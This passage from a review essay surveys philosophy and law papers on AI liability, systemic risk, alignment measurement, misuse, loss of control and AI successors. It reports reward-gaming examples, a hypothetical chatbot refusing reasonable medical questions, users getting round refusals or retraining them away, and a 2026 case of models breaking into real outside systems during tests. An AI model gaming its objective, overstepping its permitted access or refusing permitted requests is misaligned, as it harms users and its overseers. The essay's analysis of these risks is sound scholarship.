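These positions would lead to different laws. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's tracing condition could become a duty to name someone who understands a system's limits and has the authority to stop it, before the system goes into use. The AI Act's rules on human oversight are similar, but apply only to high-risk uses. A legislator who thinks companies can be responsible as groups could set a deadline for them to tell outsiders what their systems have done, with a fine for missing it. Tigard's argument would support applying existing rules before creating new kinds of liability.

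Legislators have found compensation the easiest part of the problem to address. Under an EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and people can claim for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was at fault. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to reputation, so it would not help someone whose neighbours had heard they were a murder suspect. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that a rich company may simply pay, and that compensation does not address reckless conduct that happens to cause no harm.

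### Naming the risk and the system

Some duties in EU law concern harm to society as a whole rather than to a particular applicant or suspect. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. The Act doesn't define "systemic" or specify how serious a risk must be to count.

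The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, has a significant impact and can spread widely. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model is this powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can use this to judge whether the Act's duties on systemic risk are likely to apply to it, but not to work out how much risk it may take.

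Loi's 2025 paper "Regulating the Undefined" is about systemic risk, a term the Digital Services Act leaves open for good reason. Legislators adopted the Act in October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and any complete list of risks would soon have been out of date. The drawback is that platforms are the first to assess their own risks, and can choose a reading of the law that suits them. It is also unfair to fine a company for breaking a rule if it could not have known what the rule required.

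Loi replied to Wörsdörfer's commentary under the title "Pluralism isn't Just Methodological, it's Political". The distinction would matter if, for example, a video platform's recommendations kept teenagers awake. Psychologists and computer scientists could measure the lost sleep with different methods, and their combined evidence would probably be better than either group's alone. But it wouldn't determine how much lost sleep is acceptable in return for the pleasure of watching. Teenagers, parents and the platform may disagree about that even when they accept the same figures.

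If the problem were only one of method, the European Commission could make the term precise by funding better research and publishing measurement standards. If it is also political, the law should give the people affected a formal say in which risks a platform has to reduce. Giving them a say is slower, and well-organised groups may dominate the process. But someone has to make the value judgements, and platforms now make many of them in their own risk assessments.

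Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the word "AI" causes a similar problem. They survey military uses of AI, from software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance to systems that recommend targets. For predictive maintenance, they list technical challenges such as biased data, but no ethical or legal ones. The challenges they list for target recommendation include faulty analysis and mistaken identification. A single rule for "military AI" would probably be too strict for the maintenance software or too lax for the targeting system.

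Wood and colleagues accept that a law may need the word "AI" to define its scope, and they use one of Floridi's definitions as their own working definition. When a policy deals with particular systems, they want it to specify the type of technology, what it can do, the stage of work at which people use it and how people control it. Under their template, a rule for Maria's bank could cover machine-learning systems that estimate credit risk, when lenders use them to decide on consumer loans and staff can overrule the results. The AI Act already does some of this by listing high-risk uses.

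Rules for specific uses can miss AI systems that have no specific use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Philadelphia tip raises the same problem, because a rule for AI systems that police use to assess tips would not have applied to a model that sent one. A better rule would cover any language agent (an AI system that uses a language model to plan and act) that can submit forms on public websites without a person's approval. This rule is precise enough to satisfy Wood and colleagues, but it is based on what the system can do and who can stop it rather than on its intended use.

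Legislators will not anticipate every such ability, so a broad term like "systemic risk" is still useful. The Commission could make it less vague over time by publishing its reasons whenever it decides whether a risk is systemic, so that companies and the public can base arguments on past decisions.

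## Alignment, misuse and human extinction

Even carefully written laws leave AI developers many choices about how a system should behave. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or respect the values that its designers or users intend. Authors in *Philosophy & Technology* have disagreed about which values to choose, how to tell whether a system respects them, and whether easier alignment would make people safer.

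### Norms for different conversations

In the early 2020s, developers mostly tried to improve chatbots by removing particular harms, such as hate speech. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022), which the journal published in 2023, argues that this is not enough, because a chatbot could avoid every known harm and still be bad at conversation. It begins with the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw conversation as cooperation towards a shared purpose. Grice thought speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, say only what they have good reason to believe, stay relevant and be clear.

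What these rules require depends on the purpose of the conversation. If a chatbot tells a geology student that a volcano destroyed Lisbon in 1755, it makes a serious mistake, because scientific discussion aims at reliable knowledge and the cause was an earthquake. The same sentence may be a good opening for a novelist who asked for an alternative history, since storytelling aims at originality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention Galactica, a language model for scientific work. Meta withdrew its public demonstration after three days in 2022 because the model could produce false, racist and sexist text. Players of AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model makes up the adventure, however, want the model to invent things.

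AI Dungeon also shows why a conversation's purpose can't supply every norm. In response to players' prompts, the game sometimes produced sexual stories about children. A player may have wanted that, so the reason to refuse has to come from outside the conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this. They offer their approach as a supplement to removing harms and say that the norms of any practice are open to criticism. But their theory is most useful when the purpose is clear and acceptable, and the purpose of a conversation with a general-purpose chatbot is often unclear. Someone who asks for a persuasive article full of false claims about a vaccine may be writing satire or running a disinformation campaign.

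Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also argued that no single test of truth fits everything a chatbot says. "It's raining in London" is true or false, but a promise succeeds only if the speaker keeps it. They therefore advised that chatbots with no lasting memory or means of acting should probably not make promises. Many AI systems now have both, and one that can book a bicycle repair can keep a promise to do so. Their doubts about a chatbot that says "I'm so angry right now" are harder to overcome, because the statement implies a feeling the system may not have.

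### Measuring improvement

Developers commonly align language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs, and the developers train a second model to predict these choices. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using preferences as the target. They would align each system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate. This is close to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view that a system's purpose determines how it should speak.

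In *Non-Ideal Foundations for Preference-Based AI Alignment* (2026), Pattison defends the use of preferences in alignment by drawing on a distinction in political philosophy. Ideal theorists, following John Rawls, think people should work out what perfect justice requires before correcting particular injustices. Non-ideal theorists such as Amartya Sen think people can start with the injustices they see. Pattison places RLHF in the second group because developers compare answers, reduce known harms and keep revising the model without first describing a perfectly just AI system.

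Pattison gives two reasons for doubting that an ideal would help. First, the option most like the ideal may not be the best one available, which is known as the problem of the second best. An ideal medical chatbot might diagnose an illness correctly and recommend a treatment. But if real chatbots often get the diagnosis wrong, one that only sends people to a doctor may be better than one that recommends treatments, even though it is less like the ideal. Second, an ideal is redundant if it consists of principles that are valuable on their own, such as honesty and fairness, because developers can apply those principles without it.

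According to Pattison, non-ideal methods produce "measurable improvements" by targeting obvious harms. Martin Peterson's "Aligning Technology with Human Values: The Measurement Problem", published in the journal in 2025, raises the question of whether degrees of alignment can be measured. Pattison has to be able to say that one version of a model is better aligned than another, and the main question is whether that statement is a measurement or a value judgement.

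Suppose developers test three versions of a chatbot on the same 10,000 questions:

| Version | Racist answers | Refusals of reasonable medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 800 |

If the versions are otherwise the same, B is better than A, and nobody needs a theory of perfect justice to see that. Whether C is better than B depends on how many refusals are worth accepting to prevent one racist answer. The counts are exact, but they don't determine that number. Pattison could reply that people can compare B and C directly and choose, but different people may choose differently, and the developers would then have to settle the disagreement.

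RLHF can produce a number even in such cases. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that

Pr(people prefer X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

If people choose answer X over answer Y about 73 per cent of the time, X's score is 1 point higher. The scores summarise how people choose, not whether they choose well, and can hide differences between people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the leading methods assume a single set of preferences although users differ, so it isn't clear that the resulting models satisfy users even on average. For example, if six in ten users slightly prefer blunt answers and the other four find them very upsetting, most will favour bluntness, even though gentler answers might be better on average.

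Pattison's claim is therefore strong for a particular harm that developers can count, and weaker for alignment as a whole. The broader claim is harder to assess because researchers often don't say what they mean by human values, a problem that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) raises in a review of 94 papers. Two teams could both report better alignment while measuring different things. An earlier draft of Pattison's argument, *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (2025), allows that ideals may matter more for long-term planning, duties to do good and alignment across cultures. In those cases there may be no obvious harm to count.

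### Whether easier alignment is safer

Even if developers could measure alignment perfectly, a well-aligned system might still serve someone with terrible aims. Inchul Yum raised this problem in response to a 2023 paper by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini about language agents, whose goals are written in ordinary language.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents make three alignment problems easier to solve. The first is that designers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers wanted an AI system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick, so it turned the brick upside down. The second is that a system may learn the wrong goal. Another system learned to collect keys to open chests, and kept collecting keys when there were few chests left to open. A language agent told to open the chests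 can use common sense about how many keys it needs. The third is that most neural networks are opaque. People can read a language agent's plans.

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents may have these advantages, and argues from them as follows:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI systems with people's intentions.
2. They therefore also make it easier to align AI systems with harmful intentions.
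3. This makes people more likely to build harmful systems, and makes language agents likely to do humanity more harm than good.

The second premise follows from the first, since harmful intentions are among the intentions people have. The third contains two claims, and the second needs much more support. For the first claim, Yum says that armies, repressive governments and criminals have strong reasons to build harmful systems, and that some people will do so just because they believe it has become easy. For the second, that the harm would outweigh the good, Yum lists possible benefits, such as better cancer detection, alongside possible harms, such as new biological weapons. Some of the harms would be irreversible. Criminals can also act without waiting for regulators, and causing harm is generally easier than sustaining a benefit.

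Yum doubts that developers can prevent this by restricting access or training models to refuse. Hackers steal software, some users who seem responsible are not, and people find ways around refusals. Yum compares the situation to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about "easy nukes", in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon and a ban is almost impossible to enforce. Yum still thinks it would be rash to conclude that people should avoid language agents entirely.

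In *Is Alignment Unsafe?* (2024), Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious danger and that there may be a trade-off, but objects to Yum's comparison. Many of the benefits and harms Yum lists, such as cancer detection and surveillance, depend on advances that will probably happen whether or not anyone solves alignment. An alignment method should therefore be judged by how much it changes the chance of each outcome, compared with a world in which AI research continues without it. Yum's list also leaves out the outcome that language agents were supposed to prevent, a catastrophe in which people lose control of an advanced AI system.

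Some invented figures show why the omission matters. Suppose that without a new alignment method there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe from loss of control and a 2 per cent chance of one from misuse. If the method changes these to 4 and 5 per cent, the misuse risk more than doubles but the total falls from 12 to 9 per cent. If the misuse risk rises to 9 per cent instead, the total is 13 per cent and Yum's conclusion is right. Neither philosopher offers real estimates. Kirk-Giannini's reply therefore shows that Yum has not established the conclusion, but it does not show that alignment makes the world safer.

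Yum does address loss of control when answering an objection, and says that misalignment is often fairly harmless. One example is a virtual assistant that gives unhelpful answers about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini replies that these are failures of simple systems, while people who fear a catastrophe worry about advanced systems that are good at doing things nobody intended.

Events in 2026 provide some evidence for each side. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. Some attackers used cheap open models, which supports Yum's doubts about restricting access. But the agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper versions of familiar ones, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. It is hard to know how many would have happened if the models had been capable but harder to align.

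In September, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after discounting evidence that the systems were real. This was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it is much closer to what worries Kirk-Giannini than a bad answer about cheese. It is also a reason to doubt the premise both philosophers accept. The models had instructions in ordinary language and enough common sense to do difficult work, yet they still did things their developers did not want. Language agents may be easier to align than earlier systems without being easy to align. Yum's argument could still partly hold, because criminals may be tempted by a tool they wrongly think they can control.

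The size of the trade-off also depends on whose intentions a system follows. A company can train its model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and can monitor customers who keep asking. If it releases the model for anyone to download, users can retrain it to remove the refusals, and the company will not see their requests. Yum recommends separate measures against dangerous users and dangerous systems, which is sensible whichever philosopher is right about the overall effect.

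### AI as humanity's successor

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) present AI mainly as humanity's successor. The causes of extinction they have in mind are mostly climate change and incurable viruses, and they discuss a superintelligent AI that destroys humanity only as an objection to their plan for such a successor.

Lavazza and Vilaça argue that humans have intrinsic value and may be among the few things in the universe that do. If extinction became unavoidable, they think people should try to save part of that value by building humanoid robots that carry on human knowledge, character and culture. Some robots could imitate particular people, as a robot learns to imitate a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Because people would disagree about which traits the robots should inherit, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest using machine learning to choose them.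 The plan would work best against a slow threat, since a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build any robots that weren't ready.

The robots might not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that much of the value of human life would then be lost, but say that the robots could still behave morally and might even restart conscious life from its chemical components. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply to a commentary by Walter Glannon. By their account, he questioned whether creating such beings could produce value at all, and whether machines that always chose correctly would be superior to people, who are free to do wrong. They answer that their robots would not be infallible, and agree that machine learning could not guarantee successors much better than humans. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 behaved much like typical human participants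 in tests of trust, fairness and cooperation. But a system could behave this way without experiencing anything, just as Floridi thinks AI can act successfully without intelligence.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) asks how many people would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker. They might write an ambitious novel, but neither they nor anyone else would consciously read it. Erler thinks few people would accept, and that a world of unconscious robots would be of similarly doubtful value. The case for creating AI successors would be much stronger if the robots were conscious, so Erler suggests reading the proposal as a reason to study how to create conscious AI and test for consciousness.

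Erler also objects that people should put their effort into preventing extinction, including extinction caused by AI. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors might be able to stop a rogue superintelligence. Erler replies that people with friendly AI that powerful could presumably use it to stop the superintelligence from killing everyone in the first place. Lavazza and Vilaça had also suggested that the superintelligence might itself count as a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it. Erler answers that a system designed purely as a tool is unlikely to have the qualities they want in a successor.

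In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça reply that people can try to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time, just as someone can drive carefully and still buy insurance. They add that an AI system built to save humanity could go wrong too. This is true, but it makes Erler's point about safety more important, because both projects then depend on solving alignment first. The comparison with insurance also leaves out the price, and neither Erler nor Lavazza and Vilaça estimate what the robots would cost or how much the same money could reduce the risk of a pandemic.

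### Papers on losing control of AI

The journal has published work on catastrophic risk from AI, but its titles rarely present loss of control as the main subject. Issues 37(1) and 37(3) from 2024 and 38(3) from 2025 contain 118 titles, and The Philosophy Paperboy lists another 26 from spring 2026. None of these 144 titles contains "control", "superintelligence", "catastrophe", "takeover" or "rogue". Three contain "extinction", all from the exchange that Lavazza and Vilaça began. The only one that contains "existential risk" or "existential risks" is about nuclear weapons. Five contain "alignment" or "aligning", including the titles of a paper that applies Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy to alignment and a note responding to it.

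The subject is probably less common in the journal than these issues suggest, because two of them contain the exchanges on misuse and extinction. However, searching titles can miss relevant papers, such as those by Yum and Kirk-Giannini, which discuss losing control of AI but don't use those words in their titles. The sample also covers only a small part of the journal's output, so other issues may contain papers on the subject.

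*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, deals with the dispute more directly. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct and assess three arguments that sceptics make. The first is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The second appeals to human frailty, and the third to the checkpoints at which people could intervene. They say that such scepticism has had plenty of media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. If they are right, the gap is not limited to *Philosophy & Technology*. One paper is also not enough to show that *Ethics and Information Technology* covers the subject better overall.

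The extinction debate has also continued in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics*, where Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) cites Lavazza and Vilaça but is about extinction caused by AI. Vilaça has published a response.

The titles published in *Philosophy & Technology* can't show whether its editor's views explain the shortage of such papers, because they don't reveal what the editors rejected or whether philosophers who write about losing control of AI send their work to other journals. A 2026 interview with Floridi, the editor, appeared under a headline that dismissed the theory of an AI apocalypse as disinformation, but the journal did publish Kirk-Giannini's reply, which treats such a catastrophe as a serious possibility. Submission and rejection figures by subject would be better evidence of the editors' preferences.
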